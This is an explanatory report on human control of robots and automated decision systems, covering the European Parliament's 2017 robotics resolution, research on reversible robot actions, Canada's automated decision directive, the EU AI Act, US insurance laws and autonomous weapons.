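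Electronic personality adds little to the other options for compensating victims. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker, who is owed €200,000 in compensation. Under compulsory insurance, the insurer pays. If the robot is an electronic person, the worker can claim against it, but it has only the money that its maker, owner or insurer has set aside. The worker gets the same €200,000 if that money covers the claim. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the law also lets the worker claim against the robot's maker or owner.

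The dispute bears on human control because makers and owners would have less reason to keep a robot safe and stoppable if they could shift liability for its damage to the robot itself. The European Economic and Social Committee raised this objection in its May 2017 opinion. Parliament's own position was ambiguous. Paragraph 56 puts responsibility on a human and not a robot, but adds the qualification "at least at the present stage". The liberal group had asked for a separate vote on those words, and members voted to keep them.

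Parliament voted 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions, against deleting the idea of electronic persons from the resolution. The deletion would have passed if 15 members had switched sides. Many people now remember the resolution for this idea. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personality for robots.

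The practical control clauses were easily overlooked. Parliament's own summary mentions electronic persons and control "at all times", but leaves out the surgeon's final decision, the black box, reversibility and kill switches. Delvaux's complaints on the day were about jobs and Agence Europe's headline was about basic income, so electronic persons were not the only distraction. Still, a debate about whether a robot should be a person attracts more interest than one about what its black box should record, though the second would have been more useful to someone designing a robot or investigating an accident.

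### The Commission's reply and Parliament's later texts

The Commission sent a formal reply, which the monitoring site Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, but it never proposed the directive on civil law rules for robotics that Parliament had described. In 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group, which wrote the voluntary guidelines of 2019. The Commission did not propose binding rules on human oversight until April 2021, in the draft AI Act.

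Parliament returned to the subject twice in 2020. Its resolution of 12 February, on automated decision-making and consumer protection, dealt with services more than robots. Parliament said that people must ultimately be responsible for decisions in professional fields such as medicine, law, accounting and banking, and must be able to overrule them. It also said that consumers should be able to seek human review and redress for automated decisions that are "final and permanent".

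The 2017 resolution lacked this. Its engineers' code was meant to make a robot's actions reversible, which does not help a consumer once a decision has caused a loss. With redress, a bank can compensate a customer for a house purchase that fell through, even though nobody can revive the sale. However, the February text was still a political statement, and Parliament did not use its formal power to request a law.

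Parliament used that power again on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. This time it attached a complete draft regulation. Article 7 required "full human oversight at any time" for high-risk technologies. It also required developers and users to work in a way that "allows full human control to be regained when needed", including by altering or halting the technology.

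Since 2017, human control had moved from Parliament's general remarks into an article meant to become law. The article covered software, algorithms and data, so it included programs without a physical body, which had previously been excluded. It was limited to high-risk technologies, whereas paragraph 3 had referred to intelligent machines in general. It also replaced the promise of permanent control with two weaker promises, that people would oversee the system at any time and that they could take back control when they needed to.

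Altering or halting a system changes what it does next, but does not restore a payment it has already cancelled or repair a wall it has already drilled through. Under Article 7, control therefore means being able to intervene, whereas under the 2017 code it depended on being able to undo what a robot had done.

In a separate resolution on civil liability that day, Parliament also addressed the idea of electronic persons and found no need to give AI systems legal personality.

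### Can people control an autonomous machine at all times?

The 2017 resolution defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to make decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Paragraph 3 says humans must have control at all times. If both are taken literally, a robot cannot be autonomous and under human control at the same moment. Autonomy is also a large part of what buyers pay for. Parliament praised robots for sparing people dangerous work such as cleaning up toxic sites, and expected them to bring efficiency and savings in farming, transport and care.

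Autonomy and human control conflict less if control means being able to intervene. The resolution treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on a robot's design, so a machine can work alone and still accept an order to stop. For example, while a robot clears a contaminated building, an operator who doesn't have to steer it can watch by video and stop it if it heads for the wrong door.

If its radio link fails for ten minutes, a robot designed to be under human control at all times would have to stop, because nobody can give it orders. Stopping is sensible in an empty corridor but could be disastrous if the robot is halfway through sealing a leaking tank. If it continues, it is outside human control for at least those ten minutes. Its designers have to choose in advance whether it stops or continues, so the most important human decision may be made months before the link fails.

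Speed creates the same difficulty even when the link works. Paragraph 26 says that a driver's reaction time is vital when the driver unexpectedly has to take over a driverless car, and it calls for realistic figures. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 33 metres each second. A driver who needs six seconds to look up and understand the road travels 200 metres before steering. Over that distance, the driver may be legally in charge but able to do little.

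The interval may be even shorter for software that makes contracts. The resolution mentions machines that choose trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude agreements by themselves. A company that approved each purchase would lose much of the benefit of using such a machine. It could instead cap each order at €10,000, cap the daily total and insist on a right to cancel within 24 hours. The program would then act alone within limits set by people, who could reverse some of its mistakes.

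Limits work best when people can foresee what a machine will do within them. Parliament noted that people and robots need predictability and "directability", the ability of people to direct the robot, to work together. Elsewhere it described robots that learn from their own experience in ways nobody can foresee. For example, a spending cap on a purchasing program limits the cost of a surprising purchase, but people may still not notice that the program has begun to favour an unreliable supplier.

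The October 2020 wording is more realistic because it allows for people not being in control at every moment. But it depends on someone noticing in time that control is "needed". An operator watching one robot may see it approach the wrong door, but a buyer responsible for 3,000 automated orders a day will probably learn of the unreliable supplier only when the deliveries fail to arrive.

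## When can a machine's action be undone?

The engineers' code in the European Parliament's 2017 charter makes control of a robot depend on being able to undo what it does. Roboticists in Estonia and Malaysia had proposed this ten years earlier and tested it on a robot that fits in one hand. They also defined what counts as undoing an action, which the charter does not define.

### Where the clause came from

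Each of the three sentences in the charter's clause on reversibility closely follows an earlier text. In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (2007), Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl suggested that reversibility is "a necessary condition of controllability" and a basic idea for anyone who wants to program safe and reliable robots. The first sentence of the European Parliament's clause adds only the word "being" to their sentence. The second, on what a reversibility model does, is identical to theirs.

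The third sentence, about users who undo their mistakes and get back to the "good" stage of their work, resembles a passage in Gavšin's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (2011). Gavšin is one of the three roboticists (the 2007 paper spells his name Gavshin). His passage describes the undo function in text and picture editors, though he adds that some robot interfaces have a similar one. The thesis builds on the 2007 paper, so whoever drafted the clause may have worked from the thesis alone.

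How the wording reached Parliament is unknown. The clause already appears in full in the European Parliament's draft report of 31 May 2016, which gives no source for it. The explanatory statement mentions important contributions from experts but doesn't name them, and neither does the web page of Parliament's Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which prepared the draft. Nathalie Nevejans finished her study for the committee only in October 2016, and her reference list doesn't include the paper.

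The charter changed the meaning of what it copied in two ways. Kruusmaa and her colleagues said they were speculating when they linked the most undesirable actions to irreversibility, but the charter presents the link as fact. Their main advice was that a robot should avoid actions it cannot undo, whereas the charter promises users that they can undo actions.

### How the model works

Kruusmaa and colleagues describe a robot's state as a list of its sensor readings and an action as a list of commands to its motors. In a fixed and fully known world, an action that leads from state *s* to state *s′* is reversible if some other action leads from *s′* back to *s*. If the robot is allowed several steps to return, checking whether an action is reversible means looking for a loop on a map of states.

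Floors can be slippery and motors imprecise, so the same command can have different results. The paper therefore distinguishes weak from strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if the reverse action can lead back to the starting point, and strongly reversible if it always does. Suppose a robot drives forward and then backs up over a wet patch. It usually returns to where it started but sometimes slides and stops short, so the move is only weakly reversible. The forward move may also end in several different places, and the strictest version of the definition requires a reliable way back from each of them. Kruusmaa and her colleagues used this version in their experiment.

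No robot returns to exactly the same readings, so the definition also needs a tolerance. The researchers add up the differences between the readings before the action and after the return, and count the action as undone if the total is below a chosen limit. A reversibility model is the set of actions, each paired with a reverse action, that the researchers expect to pass this test. The set can grow or shrink as the robot tries out actions.

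The paper gives the example of a robot whose two wheel counters stand at 0 and whose front sensor shows an object 8 units away. The robot drives forward 10 units, pushing the object 2 units, and then backs up 10 units. Both wheel counters are at 0 again, but the object is now 10 units away. The total difference between the readings before and after is |0 − 0| + |0 − 0| + |10 − 8| = 2. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 that Gavšin uses in a similar example, so by that standard the robot has failed to undo the push. If the tolerance were 3, the program would count the push as undone even though the object is still out of place.

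Without the front sensor, the program would have counted the trip as a perfect return. Kruusmaa and her colleagues use this effect by starting with a model based only on the wheel counters, in which every move is reversible. They then add the distance sensors and discard the moves that no longer count as reversible. Most of the discarded moves are collisions, even though nobody has told the program what a collision is.

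Whether an action counts as undone depends on what someone has chosen to measure. When an agency restores a welfare payment, its records may show the correct balance again, but they don't include the rent the person missed in the meantime.

An action that fails the test may still be reversible by a longer route. The robot could drive round the object, push it back 2 units and return to its place. With a gripper, it could drag the object back. In this model, "irreversible" means that the robot has no known way to undo the action, and better planning or equipment can provide one.

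### What the small robot learned

The experiment used a Khepera II robot, a cylinder about 7 centimetres across with two driven wheels and eight distance sensors. It could take short or long steps forward and backward, and in some runs it could also turn. The researchers told the program which moves were opposites. The robot made a random move, then the opposite move, then another random move that it did not reverse, and repeated this pattern thousands of times. It did this in a rectangular enclosure and in a triangular one only slightly larger than itself.

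Two programs learned from the same movements. The first compared readings before and after each attempted return. To judge a new move, it found the most similar earlier case and predicted a collision if the robot had failed to return in that case. The second used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's estimates in response to rewards and penalties. It received larger rewards for longer moves and lost 5 points for each collision, which it detected from stalled motors.

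When the robot only moved back and forth, both programs predicted about 80 per cent of outcomes correctly within 200 to 300 steps. When it also turned, both took about 1,900 to 2,100 steps to level off. They learned at roughly the same speed in the rectangle, but reinforcement learning was slightly faster in the triangle.

The comparison put the reversibility program at a disadvantage. It got useful information only every third step, while its rival got feedback at every step. The researchers also scored it on predicting collisions, although its task was to predict failed returns. When the wheels got stuck on an uneven patch, for example, the robot ended up exactly where it started, so the program rated its moves as perfectly reversible and predicted no collision, but the stalled motors counted as a collision.

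Kruusmaa and colleagues conclude that both methods lead to obstacle avoidance, but this experiment shows only that the programs learned to predict collisions. It didn't test whether the programs could prevent collisions, because neither one steered the robot, which kept following its random routine. The reinforcement learning program was also simple and considered only the immediate reward.

Gavšin later repeated the comparison in simulation with a Khepera and a much larger robot, the Scitos G5. Both methods started with 20 to 40 per cent correct predictions and reached 70 to 90 per cent after 3,900 steps. The reversibility method did about 10 per cent worse than the other method on the small robot and 5 per cent worse on the large one. In a separate test, his program worked out from sensor data which moves are opposites, so people may not have to supply them. The idea was attractive because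 one abstract rule might work on any machine, but he still had to choose the tolerances by hand, and he admits that this ties the method to a particular robot and task.

### Is reversibility necessary for control?

The charter's claim is true if a controllable machine is one that an operator can take from any state to any other. If an action moves such a machine from state A to state B, the operator can undo the action by taking the machine back to A. A machine with even one irreversible action is therefore not controllable in this sense.

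Reversibility is not enough for this kind of control. If a lift travels only between the ground and first floors, its operator can undo every trip but can never send it to the second floor.

Whether a lift's trip can be undone also depends on what the state includes. Every trip uses electricity and wears the cable slightly, and a return trip undoes neither. Gavšin accepts that no action is absolutely reversible in practice. A real machine's action can count as reversible only if an engineer leaves some effects out of the state or tolerates them.

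In everyday use, control means directing what happens. A demolition crew decides where to place the charges and when and in what order they explode. It clears the street and can call everything off until the last moment. If the building collapses as planned, the crew has controlled the demolition, although nobody can put the building back up. Control in this sense does not require reversibility, so the charter's claim is false.

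Of the four powers that make up human control, only undoing requires a reversible action. An incision can't be undone, but people can still approve or reject it, choose a different one or stop the robot before it cuts. People can also sometimes undo an action without controlling whether it happens. In the Australian welfare case, officials could reinstate any payment but did not control whether the computer system would cancel the next one.

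Whether an action can be undone affects when people need to intervene. If an operator can easily put a crate back, it may be enough to check where the robot left it. An explosion can't be undone, so human control is useful only before the robot sets it off.

### Useful work that nobody can undo

A ban on irreversible actions would rule out surgery, cooking and even vacuuming. Gavšin cites the vacuum cleaner as a machine that people knowingly buy for its irreversible effects. He also concedes that a robot guided only by reversibility would do nothing in most environments, because standing still is usually the safest option.

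His solution is to use reversibility as a fallback. Before the robot acts, a safety module checks whether the designers have written a rule for the situation. A rule might forbid pushing any object, or allow the robot to push chairs if it informs the owner afterwards. If no rule applies, the module works out whether the robot could undo the action.

In one version of the method, the module scores how hard an action is to undo, from zero for a perfectly reversible action to infinity for an irreversible one. It simulates different ways of acting and then returning to the original situation, and picks the one with the lowest score. With a limit of 20, the figure Gavšin used in his experiment, the robot may move a chair if moving it and putting it back would score 12, but not if it would score 35. Time and energy can both count towards the score, so an action that someone could reverse in theory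 may still be forbidden because reversing it would take too long.

Gavšin tested this with a Scitos G5 robot that covered a 5-by-4-metre floor like a vacuum cleaner. A movable round object stood somewhere on the floor. He compared three rules, in a real room and in simulation.

| Rule for the robot | Squares visited, out of 80 | Where the object ended up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the object freely | 80 | 1.5 to 1.9 metres from its starting place on average | Shortest |
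| Never move the object | 76 to 79 | Almost exactly where it started | At least 50 per cent longer |
| Push it only if the robot can push it back | 80 | Very close to where it started | 3 to 10 per cent longer |

The third rule gave better coverage and speed than a ban on touching the object, but it required a lot of preparation. Gavšin adjusted the program's model of the room by hand, and his computer needed about four hours to calculate possible ways back for the real room. He tested each rule in only a handful of runs, with a single object. The program also measured only the object's position, so it would not have detected a spill if the robot had moved a full cup of coffee and put the cup back in the right place.

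A robot that can only push objects sometimes cannot undo a push. *Assessing Safety of Object Pushing Using the Principle of Reversibility* (Gavshin and Kruusmaa, 2011) reports an experiment in which a robot could identify pushing an object into a corner as irreversible.

Designers can also penalise irreversible effects instead of forbidding them. Gavšin proposes a reward equal to the tolerance minus the difference that remains after the attempted return. In the collision described earlier, the tolerance is 0.5 and the remaining difference is 2, so the program loses 1.5 points. A perfect return earns it 0.5 points.

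A penalty for damage lets useful work continue, but a big enough reward can outweigh it. If the program gets 10 points for finishing the floor, losing 1.5 points won't stop it from shoving a vase aside. Someone has to decide how large the penalty for damaging a vase should be relative to the reward for a clean floor. That trade-off may be acceptable for furniture, but a firm limit that no reward can override makes more sense for injuries.

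Gavshin and Kruusmaa's safety module is based on the idea that reversible actions are safe, which has two further problems. First, harm can occur between an action and its reversal. If a household robot unlocks the front door and locks it again an hour later, burglars may have emptied the flat in the meantime. Second, doing nothing can also have irreversible results. A robot beside a small kitchen fire could cover the stove in foam, which would permanently ruin the dinner, or it could wait. Waiting would count as reversible only if the program leaves out the effects of the fire.

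### Running a factory robot backwards

Reversibility has a more practical use in factories, because assembly robots repeat the same steps and small errors are common, such as a part slipping or a peg missing its hole. *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots* (Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski, 2021) describes a programming system that makes a robot back out of a failed step and try again.

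The system sorts operations into three types. The robot can reverse some by making the same movements in the opposite order. Others need a different procedure, which a programmer has to write. For example, a robot that has pushed a part away must grip it before pulling it back, and it needs separate instructions to remove a screw. Some operations, such as cutting and welding, cannot be reversed. A study of 13 real industrial cases classed roughly 76 per cent of operations as reversible, though many of these required a different physical action.

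In a test, a robot assembled 100 units of each of two products. It made 22 errors, and the system corrected 18 of them (82 per cent) by running backwards and trying again. When the robot dropped a tube, for instance, it went back through the program to the point where it picks up a new one. Trying again works because physical actions vary slightly, so a peg that jams the first time may go in the second time. The researchers also ran the whole program backwards several times, without errors, to take finished products apart.

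Two of the failures show the limits of the method. In one, an air hose on the gripper got caught on the platform and pulled the gripper out of line. In the other, a screw went in at an angle and shifted a bracket. The robot could not detect the shifted bracket, so nothing triggered the program to reverse. This is the same problem as with the pushed object and the missing front sensor. Being able to reverse an action helps only if the machine or a person notices that something went wrong.

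The order in which steps are undone also matters. Lanese and colleagues describe a rule for systems that run several processes at once, under which a step can be undone only after everything that resulted from it has been undone. If a robot bolts a cover over a misplaced cable, it has to remove the cover before it can move the cable. A factory can usually do this because the product is still on the bench. It becomes harder once the product has left the building and other people rely on it.

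### Data, money, secrets and injuries

Software can often restore its own data more fully than a robot can restore a room. If a program deletes customer records, a company can load an earlier copy of its database. Suppose the company made the copy at midnight, the program deleted the records at 10 am and staff noticed at 11 am. Loading the copy brings back the deleted records but erases eleven hours of orders, unless the company can re-enter them from a log. Copies also take up storage and make the system more complex, as the software company LogRocket notes in a guide to reversible actions.

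Restoring an old copy does not help once other organisations have acted on the data. Programmers then use a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the earlier one. If a bank's software sends €500 to the wrong account, the bank can arrange a €500 payment back. Both payments stay in the records, which helps anyone who later investigates the mistake. But if the customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime, someone has to deal with the landlord separately. If the recipient has already spent the money, the bank may not get it back.

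A refund restores even less, because it replaces only money. Compensation in the Australian welfare case covered missed benefits, sometimes years later, but it could not give back any home lost in the meantime.

Secrets are a difficult case for the 2007 definition. If a program opens a medical file and sends the diagnosis to an employer, a test that compared only the file before and after would show no difference, but nobody can make the employer forget the diagnosis. The possible remedies depend on the kind of secret, because people can make a leaked password useless by changing it but cannot replace a diagnosis.

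Treatment may fully or partly restore an injured person's health, and compensation can pay for care and lost wages, but neither removes the pain the person has suffered.

The table compares these cases. The times are rough estimates for ordinary cases.

| What happens | What people can restore | What it costs or leaves behind | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot moves a chair | The chair's position | A little time and energy | Minutes |
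| A program deletes records | The records as they were in the last copy | Storage, and later changes that nobody logged | Minutes to days |
| A bank pays the wrong account | The balance, by an opposite payment | Fees and missed bills, or the full sum if the recipient has spent it | Hours to weeks |
| An agency wrongly stops a benefit | The money owed | Debts, and perhaps the loss of a home | Days to years |
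| A program leaks a password | The account's security | The effort of changing it, and anything an intruder has already seen | Minutes |
| A program leaks a diagnosis | Nothing | Lasting loss of privacy | Never |
| A machine injures someone | Health, sometimes only in part | Treatment, pain and perhaps disability | Weeks to years, or never |

A designer's promise of "reversibility" means little unless it specifies which actions can be undone, how quickly and at whose expense. Nevejans pointed out in her study for the European Parliament that the charter's licence for designers seems to have only moral force unless its terms are written into a contract, such as one between a designer and a customer. A hospital that wanted to hold a robot's maker to the promise could put these details in their contract.

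### Delay and effort

Designers can sometimes avoid the need to undo an action by making the machine wait before taking it. Matuschak's *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* gives the example of Gmail, which waits several seconds before sending an email so that people can "undo" it. Matuschak argues that designers should make actions undoable instead of asking users whether they are sure. This is also an argument against some forms of human approval, since people who see the same question repeatedly may stop reading it.

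Delaying an action so that someone can cancel it can itself do harm. A few seconds hardly matter when sending an email, but the same delay in a car's brakes could cause a crash. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Five seconds may be enough to spot a wrong address, but a person who is about to lose a benefit may need weeks to receive a letter, find documents and get advice.

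When a delay is impractical or too short, designers can make irreversible actions harder to carry out. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* calls this the principle of commensurate effort, under which effects that are difficult to undo should be difficult to produce. If a deleted file is hard to recover, deleting it should take more effort than renaming it. People may not see the danger themselves. Course notes from UC Irvine warn that users find it hard to understand why they cannot undo something that happens only inside a program, such as overwriting a document.

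In the Australian welfare system, an official could cancel a payment with one data entry, but putting the loss right could take the claimant far more work.

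## Which decisions should be reserved for people?

Several governments and international bodies use reversibility to help determine which decisions a machine may make alone. Others reserve certain decisions for particular professionals, such as judges and doctors. States still disagree on what the rule should be for weapons.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, issued it. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers even systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

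Before using a system, a department has to place it at one of four levels. The table shows the effects and approvals listed in the 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, with the current score ranges.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may make it | No special approval |
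| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may make it | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must make it | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must make it | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendment, in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also allowed people to override systems at every level and required departments to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects. These records could show whether people ever disagree with the systems they are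 supposed to control.

### How a system gets its score

The level depends on the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Staff answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages that risk, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for managing risk, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score.

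Suppose a Canadian department assessed a program that cancels welfare payments, like the one in Australia. The maximum scores below are current, and the example scores are invented.

| Area of risk | Maximum | Welfare program |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 4 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Effects on people and the environment | 52 | 38 |
| Data | 55 | 20 |
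| Total | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 out of 169 is 54 per cent, which puts the program at Level III, so an official would have to make each cancellation decision. If the department had consulted widely, documented its data and planned an appeals process, it might earn 62 of the 77 points for managing risk. That is just over 80 per cent, so the tool would reduce the risk score to 78.2, or 46 per cent. The program would then drop to Level II and be allowed to cancel payments by itself.

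This assumes that the tool sets the level from the reduced figure, which the rules call the "current score". If so, the deduction removes the requirement for a human decision for any system with a risk score between about 86 and 99 points. Some of the measures that earn the deduction, such as a good appeals process, make harm easier to undo, but others, such as documenting where the data came from, don't help someone who has just lost their rent money.

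Reversibility also counts for less in the score than the descriptions of the levels suggest. The questions about effects, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them, are worth at most 52 points, or 31 per cent of the total. The questions about data have a higher maximum. A system with the worst answer to all the questions about effects would stay at Level II unless it scored about 34 more points elsewhere. Although the directive describes Level IV effects as irreversible and perpetual, a system with irreversible effects may not reach even Level III.

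### Departments that score themselves

The officials who want to use a system also answer the questions about it. A published example is Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a prototype AI assistant. The assistant gathers information and makes recommendations for staff who resolve federal employees' pay problems, starting with a type of case that has been open for more than a year.

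The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its score is not directly comparable with the current maximum. It gave 3 points for public scrutiny of the project, 3 for vulnerable clients and 4 because the system would make assessments that require judgement. It rated the effects of decisions as likely reversible (2 points) and brief (1 point). The deduction cut the total from 54 points to 46, which put the assistant at Level II. The directive would have allowed such a system to make decisions alone, but the department chose to leave every decision to its staff.

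Some of the answers look too low. The department expected "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, for 1 point, citing cost savings and faster service, although the cases are about people's pay. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the staff's work would be more satisfying. Neither explanation mentions the employee who gets the wrong salary because an agent followed bad advice. The department called the effects reversible because staff can amend an incorrect transaction, but the employee may miss a mortgage payment before they do.

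Even honest officials can score a system too low. A higher level means more outside review, training and senior approval, so they have a reason to choose the milder of two plausible answers. The instructions also tell them to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer. A team that has never studied how long a wrong decision affects people can therefore get a lower score than a team that found that the effects last for years.

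According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), outside experts review the assessment only from Level II upwards. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake.

The levels of different systems are also hard to compare. In one Government of Canada assessment, a tool that helps manage employment insurance work scored 30 points and was rated Level I, with no peer review or notice to claimants required. In another, a tool that prioritises recalculations of employment insurance claims scored 27 points and was rated Level II. Different versions of the questionnaire may explain why the lower score received the higher level, but a claimant who reads both documents cannot tell which tool is riskier.

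### How departments have applied the directive

Departments have to publish their assessments, but few appeared in the first years. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported only one early in the scheme. *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, a later article by researchers in The Conversation, found 18. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them about immigration. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many systems departments were using.

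Officials quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that early assessments completed by IT staff were often weak. IT staff know how a program works but may know little about the people it affects. The Treasury Board Secretariat now recommends using a team with expertise in services, business processes, data and system design.

In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) reported a perfect score on the directive in the government's management review and said it had published more assessments than any other department. IRCC also noted that the Immigration and Refugee Board, which hears asylum claims, had conducted no assessments. The board had not bought AI services either, so it may have had no system to assess.

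The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed scope, peer review, explanations and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges. None of this is an audit of the scores. Independent assessors would have to answer the same questions about a sample of systems and compare the resulting levels with those the departments chose. They would also have to look for systems that no department had assessed.

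### Irreversible effects and matters of life and death

In 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for "final human determination" where effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where a decision may involve life and death. It also allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, but says that, as a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions.

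Under this clause, one irreversible effect is enough to reserve a decision for people, whatever the answers to other questions. A department could not offset that effect with careful paperwork. But the recommendation is not binding, and governments must decide for themselves what counts as difficult to reverse.

Taken literally, the clause also covers machines that save lives because they don't wait for a person. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock, often while the patient is unconscious. Requiring a doctor to approve each shock would kill some of the patients the rule is meant to protect. The rule makes sense only if the human determination can come earlier, when a doctor and patient decide to implant the device and the doctor sets which rhythms it responds to. But then the owner of almost any machine could claim to have made the final determination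 by switching it on.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes reversibility one factor in deciding which systems to regulate more strictly. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use in one of those areas if it poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including whether people can override the system, how many people it could harm, how dependent they are on the result, how large the benefits are and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

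Lawmakers qualified the criterion on reversibility by specifying that an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Under this rule, the Canadian pay department's argument that staff can amend a transaction would not be enough if the wrong payment had damaged an employee's health.

Article 7 has no weights or scores, so the Commission must judge how to balance the criteria. This prevents the kind of deduction that moves a welfare program from Level III to Level II, but makes the result harder to predict. The Commission also cannot use Article 7 to add a harmful use outside the eight areas, even if its effects are irreversible. Listing a use triggers design and oversight duties but does not reserve the decision for a person, so a system may still act alone while people watch.

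### Judges and doctors

A legislature can avoid scoring by naming the people who must decide. The European Parliament's non-binding 2017 resolution recommended this for robotic surgery. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 does it for judges and doctors. Judges keep every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. AI may support diagnosis and treatment, but doctors must make the decision.

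A recital to the AI Act likewise says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "human-driven". It makes an exception for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments before publication. Without such an exception, a rule about judges would also cover routine tasks such as assigning courtrooms.

Sorting decisions by profession is practical because people can easily tell whether a judge or doctor made the decision, and these professionals already have training, duties and disciplinary bodies. But the rule protects people only when their case reaches one of the chosen professions. A minor property dispute goes to a judge, while the Australian system could cut off someone's only income without involving a judge or doctor. Judges have guarded their role for centuries and are well placed to defend it in law. Benefit officers have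 less influence over legislation, though their decisions can be just as serious.

Several US states have laws that reserve some health insurance decisions for people. Insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they don't consider it medically necessary, and many use software to help assess claims. The laws differ in what they leave to the software.

| State | In force | Rule on refusals for lack of medical necessity |
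|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed health professional may decide on medical necessity; software may not deny, delay or change care on this ground |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care |
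| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Suppose a program marks a request for a back scan as unnecessary, and a doctor reads the file and agrees, partly because of the program's analysis. Refusing the scan would be lawful in Nebraska because the program was not the sole basis for the refusal. In Arizona, the refusal's legality would depend on whether the doctor used independent judgement. In Texas, lawyers could argue about whether the program had "partly" made the decision.

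Arizona's requirement for individual review addresses a real problem. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor had signed every refusal, so a rule requiring only a doctor's decision might have changed nothing. The state laws also leave out many patients, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. These plans cover most American workers with insurance through their jobs.

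These laws still let software approve treatment. This limits the harm a mistake can do to a patient, since a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may leave someone ill. Canada's immigration department divides decisions on work permit extensions in a similar way. According to its *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, the department's tools can find applicants eligible in routine cases. An officer then checks whether the applicant may remain in Canada and makes the final decision. If the tools don't approve an applicant's eligibility, an officer reviews the case and may still approve it.

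Letting machines approve requests but not refuse them keeps much of the gain in speed. But a doctor could still carry out a harmful operation that a program approved, and applicants without automatic approval wait longer. If the tool regularly fails to approve people with unusual work histories, they face delays even if officers eventually approve all of them.

### Weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), someone activates the weapon, which then compares sensor data with a stored description of its targets. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because an operator chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

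A person makes the last choice here by activating the weapon, but as in the Australian welfare case, that choice may not cover the question that matters. A commander who sends out a weapon to look for targets has not decided whether to attack the truck it finds an hour later.

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It started from the ideas that using force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person must understand the situation rather than press a button because a computer suggests it. The US Department of Defense uses a different standard. Its Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why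 to use a weapon, but need not control each attack manually.

A commander might send a drone to spend two hours searching 25 square kilometres for enemy radars. The commander has studied the area and believes that no civilians are near the likely targets, which could satisfy the American standard. But if a bus full of refugees stops beside a radar after 90 minutes, that judgement is out of date. Control is still meaningful only if the commander would learn about the bus and could call off the attack.

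Governmental experts discussing these weapons at the UN have looked for ways to keep such judgements valid. Their 2023 report recommended limits, where necessary, on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. A drone that searches for ten minutes is less likely to come across an unforeseen bus than one that searches for two hours. A 2025 draft of their text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American and campaigners' terms and lets each side interpret the phrase in its own way.

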